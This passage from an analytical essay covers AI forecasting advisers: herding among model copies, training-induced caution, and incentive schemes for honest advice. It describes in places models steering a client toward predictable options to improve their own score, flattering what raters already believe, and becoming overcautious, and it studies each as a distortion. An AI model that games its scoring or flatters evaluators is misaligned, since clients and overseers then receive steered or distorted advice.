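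Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. The model won 80.9% of the 68 disagreements where the price was within 10 points of 50%, but only 19.8% of the 81 where it was above 90% or below 10%. These figures have no margins of error, and the same question can appear up to five times, so they are less certain than the counts suggest.

The model's 19.8% win rate does not by itself justify deferring to a firm consensus, because the market gave those outcomes less than a 10% chance. If a win means that the outcome fell on the model's side of the price, the upsets happened about twice as often as even the highest of those prices implied. The model's disagreements may have contained real information that it overstated, since its squared error in these cases was 72% larger than the market's. But the win rate is based on only 16 wins, so it could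 also be chance.

A client can use an opinion like this without accepting it in full. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated how much weight to give a model's forecast relative to a market price. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, combines ten forecasts, each researched separately by a language model. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, it had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The best weighted average, about one third system and two thirds market price, scored 0.106, better than either alone. If the price is 5% and the system's forecast is 50%, this average is 20%.

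The result shows that choosing advisers by accuracy alone can mean rejecting the more useful one. A model that repeated the market price would score 0.111 and beat the system. But a client who can already see the price would learn nothing from that model, while the less accurate system would improve his forecast. The estimate of one third is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%, but even the low end means that the system added some information.

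Alur and colleagues also tested the effect of giving models the market price. On 76 easier market questions, the price improved the score of a model without web search from 0.116 to 0.103 (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.096, so this model would have done better by copying it. The full system, which had web search, improved from 0.085 to 0.075 and beat the price alone. Neither result suggests that the models relied too heavily on the market.

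### When models copy one another

A market price draws on many people's information. When models read one another's choices, the apparent consensus may rest on a few early choices.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how popular each one was. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 computer-generated songs. In each run, 720 copies of one model took turns, each with its own invented background and musical tastes. Each copy chose four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any songs it liked.

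Hashemi and colleagues showed a count of earlier recommendations beside each song title in some runs, and in others they also listed the most recommended songs first. They ran each arrangement eight times per model. They also had 1,440 copies choose without seeing any counts, which shows how much copies of the same model agree without that information.

They measured how far each run departed from these independent choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical:

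*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the run and *q*ᵢ is its share when the copies chose independently. If two songs each got half of the recommendations when the copies chose independently, a 60–40 split in the run has a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split one of 0.19.

On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as the people in the original experiment when only counts appeared, and four times as far when the list was also ranked. Models that reason step by step before answering copied less. The others diverged 2.4 times as far as these models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranked lists. With ranked lists, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

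For every model, with ranked lists, the recommendations of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Human groups tended to recover from a bad start, and in 15 of their 16 runs, downloads were closer to independent tastes in the second half than in the first. The models showed no such improvement on average with ranked lists.

The human figures are only a rough benchmark. People listened to the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the models read lyrics and always tried four. The limit of four mattered because a copy could recommend only songs it had chosen to read. When Hashemi and colleagues let copies choose 12 titles, copying decreased but the main patterns remained.

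The copies' behaviour resembles an informational cascade, although the popularity counts carried little information when they reflected the choices of only a few early copies. It is not reputational herding, because the copies had no career to protect. Each acted only once, and nobody rewarded them for good taste or for conforming.

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) tested how often a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question after learning one other agent's answer. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the other agent chose the option to which the model had initially given the second-highest probability, and 29% of the time when the other agent chose the option with the lowest probability.

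Models changed their answers most often when their initial confidence was low and the other answer had seemed plausible, which is reasonable. They also did so slightly more often when the prompt gave the other agent a graduate degree instead of a high school diploma (51% versus 46%). But on factual questions, accuracy fell when the other agent named the model's second choice. The researchers had picked that answer without regard to whether it was right, so it was weak evidence, but the model had no information about how it was chosen.

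### Caution and hedging

The best-known evidence that training makes language models cautious comes from 2023 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) took a version of Mistral 7B that had received little training in good behaviour and trained it further on about 180 questions with approved answers, which were meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest. Afterwards, 98% of its answers to a question about its attitude to investing described it as risk-averse, whereas most of the original model's answers had described it as risk-neutral.

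The trained model also invested less when Ouyang and colleagues gave it $10 and offered a gamble with equal chances of doubling or losing whatever it staked. The gamble yields no gain on average, so investing less was not a mistake. In a more useful test, the models divided money between American shares and government bonds, and the trained model was again more conservative. Telling it to love risk did not fully undo the change.

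Too much caution also made the models' forecasts useless to a client, although some caution improved them. Ouyang and colleagues had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score how much each company's investment would grow. The original model's scores averaged 0.124 and helped predict actual investment. After training on harmlessness alone, the average fell to 0.050, but the scores became more informative. After training on all three qualities, the model almost always answered "no change". Its average score was 0.001, and its scores alone no longer predicted investment.

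This training did not use real outcomes or people's ratings of the model's own answers. One of the approved answers was a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, and a small model may learn from examples like that to avoid firm answers in general. The result is therefore weak evidence about approval-trained models, which learn from far more varied judgements.

Alur and colleagues reported a different kind of caution in 2025: models that move their probabilities towards 50%. They give examples in which a model stopped at 95% for an event that was practically certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They corrected the system's combined forecasts by making them more extreme:

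*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* = √3

This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On 498 questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108.

Alur and colleagues think training on human approval is the likely cause of the hedging, but they didn't test this. Averaging could explain part of it. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that raises his estimate to 70%. Together, their evidence supports 84%, but their average forecast is still 70%, which is too cautious even though neither forecaster hedged. The same formula also improves the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who can't have been trained on human approval the way a language model is. The best value of *a* for them is 1.72, almost exactly √3.

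Hedging is not universal either. Some of the outcome-trained forecasters discussed in the previous section became overconfident.

### Which cause fits the evidence?

Four explanations account for at least some of these findings without any outcome feedback.

| Explanation | What it could explain | An observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Ratings that match the first sentence of a report, and the hedged tone of professional advice | The habit is already present in a model that has only learned to predict text |
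| Training on approval | Agreement with whoever is named in the prompt, and careful-sounding answers | The habit grows when developers train the same model on human ratings |
| Rational weight on good evidence | Better forecasts with a market price, and more changes of mind when unsure | The model moves less when the prompt says that the source has a poor record |
| Shared training data | Similar answers from models that can't see one another | Agreement remains when the other answers are hidden |

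Shared training data can't explain why agreement rises when a rating or popularity count is shown, since the same model answered in both conditions. It may explain some of the agreement that exists without those cues. In Lee, Mostafa and Shastri's study, the correlation between the models' errors and the market's was between 0.19 and 0.41, even though the models couldn't see the prices. But some questions are harder than others, and this alone would produce a positive correlation.

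Rational weighting fits the evidence from market prices well but fits the evidence from song counts badly. Imitation is harder to rule out, because every model in these studies learned from human text. Training on approval is also a plausible explanation. Hashemi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models favour answers that agree with a user's stated view, even when agreeing makes the answers less accurate.

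Reasoning models copied less than other models. Developers commonly train them with a reward for right answers, so this would fit the idea that such rewards discourage copying. But reasoning models also scored higher on a general index of ability, and with ranked lists the most able models diverged least, whatever their training. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they choose, which may itself make them less dependent on the counts. This comparison can't separate the effects of rewards, ability and written reasoning.

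None of the studies varies outcome feedback on its own. Hu and Zhao come closest with a further experiment that trained three small models on pairs of answers. The preferred answer argued for the rating that the share's later return had justified, and the rejected one followed the analyst. After training, Qwen3-8B was right 38.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the untrained model when it could see the analyst's rating. But Hu and Zhao had also told the model that wrote the preferred answers to disregard the analysts, so the improvement could come from the outcomes, that instruction, or both.

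Researchers could isolate the effect of outcome feedback by training several copies of one model on the same questions, with the same consensus in every prompt. One copy would receive rewards based on actual outcomes. Another would receive rewards based on outcomes shuffled at random between questions, so it would get the same amount of training but learn nothing from the results. If the first copy followed the consensus more than the second, and followed it more closely the longer it trained, outcome feedback would be the likely cause.

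That alone would not make the change a distortion, since a model rewarded for accuracy should learn to rely on a good consensus. A model would show a distortion if it gave the consensus more weight than accuracy justified, for example by continuing to follow analysts in a field where they had usually been wrong. The experiment with market contracts in the previous section would be the equivalent test for caution.

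## How can advisers be judged without punishing sound but risky advice?

An organisation with overcautious advisers could pay them a bonus when a risky project succeeds. Lukyanov and colleagues show that it can get the same advice for less money by instead paying them when a risky project fails. Other proposals change what the evaluator sees, set advisers against one another, or judge the advice before anyone knows how it turned out.

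### Paying after a failure

In the earlier example of the career wedge, the organisation wants advisers to recommend every project with more than a 50% chance of success, but concern for their reputations raises the cutoff to 52.5%. To lower the cutoff to 50.8%, the organisation would have to give an adviser who sees exactly that chance of success an extra incentive to recommend the project, worth about 1.4 points of reputation. Either of these payments would provide it.

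| Payment | Size, in points | Chance that the adviser at the cutoff receives it | Average chance over all risky recommendations | Average cost per risky recommendation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a success | 2.74 | 50.8% | 62.9% | 1.72 |
| After a failure | 2.83 | 49.2% | 37.1% | 1.05 |

Most advisers who recommend a project are more confident than the adviser at the cutoff and would have recommended it anyway. They usually succeed, so they would collect most of the bonuses without changing their advice. Payments after failure cost 39% less because these advisers fail less often. Averaged over all cases, including those in which the adviser plays safe, failure payments cost 0.0051 and bonuses cost 0.0084, in units where a successful project earns the organisation 10.

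The argument doesn't depend on advisers disliking risk, and it holds for almost any spread of confidence among them. Failure also remains unattractive, since in the example an adviser who fails still loses some reputation and about 37 points' worth of money instead of 40.

Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that the organisation should never remove all the excess caution. The next table shows the cost per case in the same units.

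| Confidence cutoff | Value lost to caution | Failure payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5%, with no payments | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.0126 |
| 50.8% | 0.0012 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |
| 50%, with no excess caution | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

A project with a 50.5% chance of success is barely worth doing, so the organisation loses almost nothing when an adviser declines it. To get him to recommend it, the organisation would have to pay advisers more for every failed project, including those they would have recommended anyway.

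A job guarantee or severance pay would also protect advisers, as would a rule requiring a record of whether a decision was defensible when the adviser made it. Davies points to earlier work in which tenure and severance pay improve decisions by weakening career incentives. In his own model, a client may prefer an older adviser to a more competent younger one, because the older adviser has less future employment to lose and so is more willing to give advice that tests his competence.

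Many organisations would struggle to justify paying advisers after visible failures. If a rule caps these payments, the cheapest policy is to pay up to the cap and add a bonus for success. If a rule forbids them, correcting advisers' caution may cost more than it is worth.

The remedy also depends on advisers not knowing their own ability. Chen's surgeons, who do know theirs, already take too many risks, and protecting them from failure would encourage them to take even more. The savings can disappear if the organisation can cut base salaries, since it could then recover the cost of either payment from the adviser's wage.

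The cost comparison does not apply to an AI adviser in training, because reward points cost the developer nothing. The argument for only partial correction does not apply either. If a reward gives losses more weight than the client does, the developer can reduce the penalty until the two match.

Protecting a model from replacement has a drawback once clients are using it, because they have to keep it after a failure. The nearest equivalent to a job guarantee would be a promise not to replace the model until it has handled enough cases to be judged. In the earlier comparison of models with different cutoffs, that took about 50 cases per model. The promise would mainly keep clients and developers from replacing a model too soon, whether or not the model was concerned about being replaced.

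### Keeping vetoes confidential

An organisation can also protect advisers by checking risky recommendations before acting on them. In the same example, suppose a reviewer catches 4% of bad projects and never stops a good one. The extra incentive that an adviser at the 50.8% cutoff needs then falls from 1.4 points to 0.6 if outsiders learn about the vetoes, and to 0.3 if they don't.

A public veto hurts an adviser's reputation as much as a failure, because both show that he recommended a bad project. It helps him only by sparing him the financial loss. If the organisation keeps vetoes confidential, outsiders can't distinguish a vetoed project from one he advised against, so a veto does him little harm. Confidentiality slightly lowers the reputation of advisers who did play safe, from 50% to 49.9%, because outsiders suspect they may have had a project vetoed.

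This advantage holds only when the reviewer catches very few bad projects. Advisers no longer need extra encouragement once the reviewer catches about 5% of bad projects confidentially, or about 7% publicly. A more effective reviewer would make advisers bolder than the organisation intended. The organisation would then have to reward safe advice to restrain them, and confidentiality could raise the cost. Few organisations would use a reviewer who misses 19 bad projects out of 20, so the example gives little support for confidentiality in general.

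A company could use a person or a second model to check an AI adviser's recommendations in the same way. Publishing the vetoes would affect the model's incentives only if someone rated the model's ability from its public record. A reward equal to the client's gain or loss doesn't depend on such ratings.

### Hiding the choice but showing the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes seeing what an adviser chose from seeing how the choice turned out. In his model, seeing the result helps the evaluator, but seeing the choice as well can do harm.

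In his main example, restated here in terms of investment, half of all projects are good and half of all advisers are able. Able advisers always recognise a good project but can only guess about a bad one, while weak advisers always guess. An adviser who thinks a project is good therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one who thinks it is bad. If the evaluator sees both the choice and the result, and assumes that advisers follow their impressions, the advisers' reputations are as follows.

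| Choice | The project is good | The project is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 67% | 50% |
| Decline | 0% | 50% |

Investing is never worse for an adviser's reputation and is sometimes much better. Every adviser therefore invests, whatever they think of the project, and is right half the time, so the evaluator learns nothing about which advisers are able.

If the evaluator learns only whether the choice was right, an adviser's reputation rises to 60% when he is right and falls to 33% when he is wrong. He now does best by following his own impression, which is right 62.5% of the time. The evaluator gets better decisions and also learns something about the adviser's ability.

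Hiding the choice helps only when one impression is much stronger evidence of ability than the other. In the example, if able advisers mistook no more than a quarter of bad projects for good ones, they would follow their impressions even when the evaluator could see their choices, and the evaluator could learn more by watching. Prat notes that a promise not to look is hard to keep, because the evaluator has the most to learn from looking in the cases where the promise is most valuable.

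In this model, the fear of a visible failure deters conformity. An evaluator who is more likely to see the result can therefore see more of the choice without encouraging conformity. Prat suggests that organisations should not reveal decisions before their consequences are known, and he observes that freedom-of-information laws often allow secrecy while officials are still deliberating. In Sweden, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it.

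*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) argues that even information about results can do harm if one kind of mistake is worse than another. For example, a bridge inspector who thinks there is a 10% chance of collapse will call the bridge safe if he wants to be right, although the town would rather close it. Giving an AI adviser a reward equal to the client's gain or loss avoids this problem, but giving it a point for each correct verdict doesn't.

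Such a reward also hides the adviser's choice in Prat's sense, because a program can calculate it without any judge reading the advice. Similarly, a fund manager's choices are hidden when his clients see only his returns. But an evaluator cannot judge advice to decline a project without learning how the project would have done. Under chosen-action feedback, a refusal produces no result, and the missing result reveals what the adviser chose.

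### Hiding who has a conflict of interest

An organisation can make advice public without revealing each adviser's interests. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) considers a panel of advisers, each with a type of interest known to an auditor, such as funding from the industry under review. All sign their reports, and the truth eventually comes out. The auditor can publish each member's interest, publish nothing, or publish only how many members lean each way.

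Naming the panel members who have conflicts of interest gives them an excuse for being wrong. If an adviser with industry funding calls a chemical safe and turns out to be wrong, people assume he was speaking for his funders, so they learn little about his ability. Keeping the conflicts secret removes the excuse but leaves readers unsure how much bias to allow for. Publishing only the number of members with conflicts lets readers judge how biased the panel is as a whole without giving any particular member an excuse.

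Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how much reputation an adviser gains by following evidence that goes against his interest. When the panel is large and hardly anyone does this, the gain is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large under the count. If the advisers' reports stay the same, readers learn exactly as much about the chemical from the count as from the full list of names.

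The ratio applies only near the point where everyone follows their own interest. Under all three policies, it remains possible that nobody follows the evidence. The count also doesn't keep anyone anonymous if readers can look up who funds whom. That limits its use for AI advisers, because clients usually know which company made a model and what that company sells.

### Scoring advisers against each other

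Proper scoring rules can reward a single adviser for steering the client towards predictable options. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of intensive-care patients who have a 90% risk of dying without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Suppose the hospital asks an adviser to forecast both risks, picks the treatment with the lower forecast, and grades that forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. An honest adviser expects a score of 0.16, because the patients get extra care. If he falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it and he expects a score of 0.09.

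The proposed remedy is to ask at least two advisers and reward each for how far he beats the average of the others. In one version, the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast any adviser gives for each treatment. If two advisers both tell the lie about extra care, neither beats the other, and the shared lie is unstable because either would gain by switching to the honest 20%. The patients would then receive extra care, and the honest adviser would expect a Brier score of 0.16 against his rival's 0.72 (lower is better).

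Steering the hospital towards an easy case no longer helps an adviser, because the case is equally easy for the rival. The advisers can't gain as a group either, because their rewards always add up to zero. Unlike paying an adviser a share of the client's result, this method doesn't require anyone to put a value on each outcome. The paper proves that, among formulas that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this kind can make honesty worthwhile while letting the client always take the best option, so developers are unlikely to choose one by chance.

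The experiments used a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast changed the client's decision, which training on past events would not do. Under an ordinary score, models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the client's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, accuracy and the client's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer.

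The proofs assume that all advisers have the same information. If one adviser knows more than his rival about an option, he expects to beat him on it, so he has a reason to get the client to choose it. The simulation included slight differences between forecasts, and the advice remained honest. Two copies of one model, given the same documents, would come fairly close to having the same information, but models from different companies, each with its own data and search tools, might not.

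### Choosing between two chatbots

People often train chatbots by comparing two answers and rewarding the better one, without waiting for any outcome. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* models this with a human rater who wants to reward a chatbot that has the answer over one that is guessing.

Suppose the correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The rater's own estimate is never off by more than 0.5, so the rater can rule out any answer further than that from the estimate. If only one of the two answers remains, the rater picks it. If both remain, the rater has no reason to believe one more than the other.

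If the rater then tosses a coin, the guessing chatbot does best by answering 0, which the rater finds plausible 50% of the time, compared with only 25% for an answer of 1. This is the familiar pull towards what the evaluator already expects, and it leads a chatbot to tell users what they are inclined to believe.

The rater can remove this incentive to play safe by favouring the more extreme of two equally plausible answers, meaning the one less likely to match what a rater expects. For the bonus to be the right size in this example, a guess of 0 should win 42% of the times it is plausible, and a guess of 1 should win 83%. Either guess then wins 21% of the time overall, so playing safe gains nothing. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, and the rater picks that chatbot 79% of the time, the most any procedure could achieve.

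The rule applies only when two answers seem equally credible, so the rater never has to reward the less credible one. Basing rewards on how likely the rater thinks each chatbot is to be informed would not work, because equally credible answers would earn the same reward and chatbots would again have a reason to make safe guesses.

Real raters don't seem to behave this way. The paper cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people give higher ratings to answers that match their own beliefs. A developer could instruct raters to prefer the less expected answer in a tie, but too strong a preference would presumably encourage wild guesses. Even with the right rule, the model has another equilibrium in which neither chatbot conveys any information.

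The proof assumes that one chatbot has the answer, but the result also holds when both are imperfectly informed, as long as the weaker one has only a degraded version of the stronger one's information, such as a summary of the same document. The proof fails if each has independent evidence, which is usually the case when a client consults two advisers for a second opinion, and is also when hearing both is most useful.

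### Judging the reasoning before the result

An adviser who recommends only projects with a 70% chance of success is doing well, but about one such adviser in seven will see at least five of his first ten projects fail. Someone who judged him by results alone might think he was guessing. Judging his reasoning when he gives the advice would remove this luck, and it also works for advice whose outcome nobody will ever see.

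The drawback is that evaluators have to measure the advice against their own opinion. The earlier example of the parliamentary bill shows what can go wrong. Suppose everyone thinks the bill has a 60% chance of passing, and the adviser privately hears that it will fail. The table gives the reputation he expects if the evaluator takes his report at face value.

| What he says | If the evaluator waits for the vote | If the evaluator judges him before the vote |
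|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 35% | 35% |
| "Pass" | 22% | 44% |

If the evaluator judges the adviser before the vote, "pass" sounds more competent only because it is more likely to be true, so the adviser repeats the common view. He would have been honest if the evaluator had waited for the result. Prat describes a related model by Canice Prendergast in which a worker has some idea of what his manager believes and slants his report towards it, even though his career is not at stake. The manager may do better to pay a fixed wage, which makes the worker report honestly but put in little effort.

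This evaluator hears only the adviser's conclusion. Reasoning can include evidence the evaluator can check, such as a calculation or a document. An adviser who can prove that the bill has lost its majority needn't fear sounding foolish. Judging the reasoning therefore works best when the important evidence can be shown to others, and worst when the advice rests on the hunches and experience that often make an adviser worth consulting.

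Developers can judge AI advisers by their reasoning on a large scale, because models write out their reasons and a person or another model can grade them immediately. But a grading model trained on much the same text as the adviser may share its conventional opinions, and would then rate advice as well reasoned just because it agrees with those opinions.

Outcomes can help to check the graders. If the recommendations they call unsound succeed as often as the ones they praise, the graders are probably enforcing their own views. This check works only if someone acts on some of the criticised advice. It pools many outcomes, so luck largely averages out and no recommendation is blamed for a single failure.

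### Asking for probabilities

A client who asks for odds instead of a yes or no can see when an adviser is barely persuaded. If the stated odds are honest, the adviser's career concerns no longer distort the decision. Over many cases, the client can also check whether projects rated at 60% succeed about 60% of the time.

An adviser who cares about his reputation may distort a probability forecast just as he would a recommendation, unless a scoring rule rewards him for honesty. If the client tries only one option, the forecasts for the others can't be checked against outcomes. Suppose an adviser thinks that each of a group of projects has a 55% chance of success but reports 45%, and the client declines them all. The projects he does endorse can still succeed as often as he forecast, so his record won't reveal that he understated the chances of the others.

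The client could expose this by trying some rejected projects at random, but it would be slow and expensive. The client would need about 100 trials to distinguish a true success rate of 55% from one of 45% with reasonable confidence. Trying one rejected project in ten, the client would reach that number only after about 1,000 rejections. If gains and losses are equal in size and the adviser was honest, the trials will on average cost the client as much as ten failed projects.

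*Joint Scoring Rules* offers a way to keep advisers honest without risking a disastrous option, provided they share the same information. The client chooses at random only among options that would be acceptable if the true odds were known, and the advisers still have a strict incentive to be honest about each of those options. The client must still wait for the outcome. For an AI adviser, simulations or records such as share prices can sometimes replace real trials.
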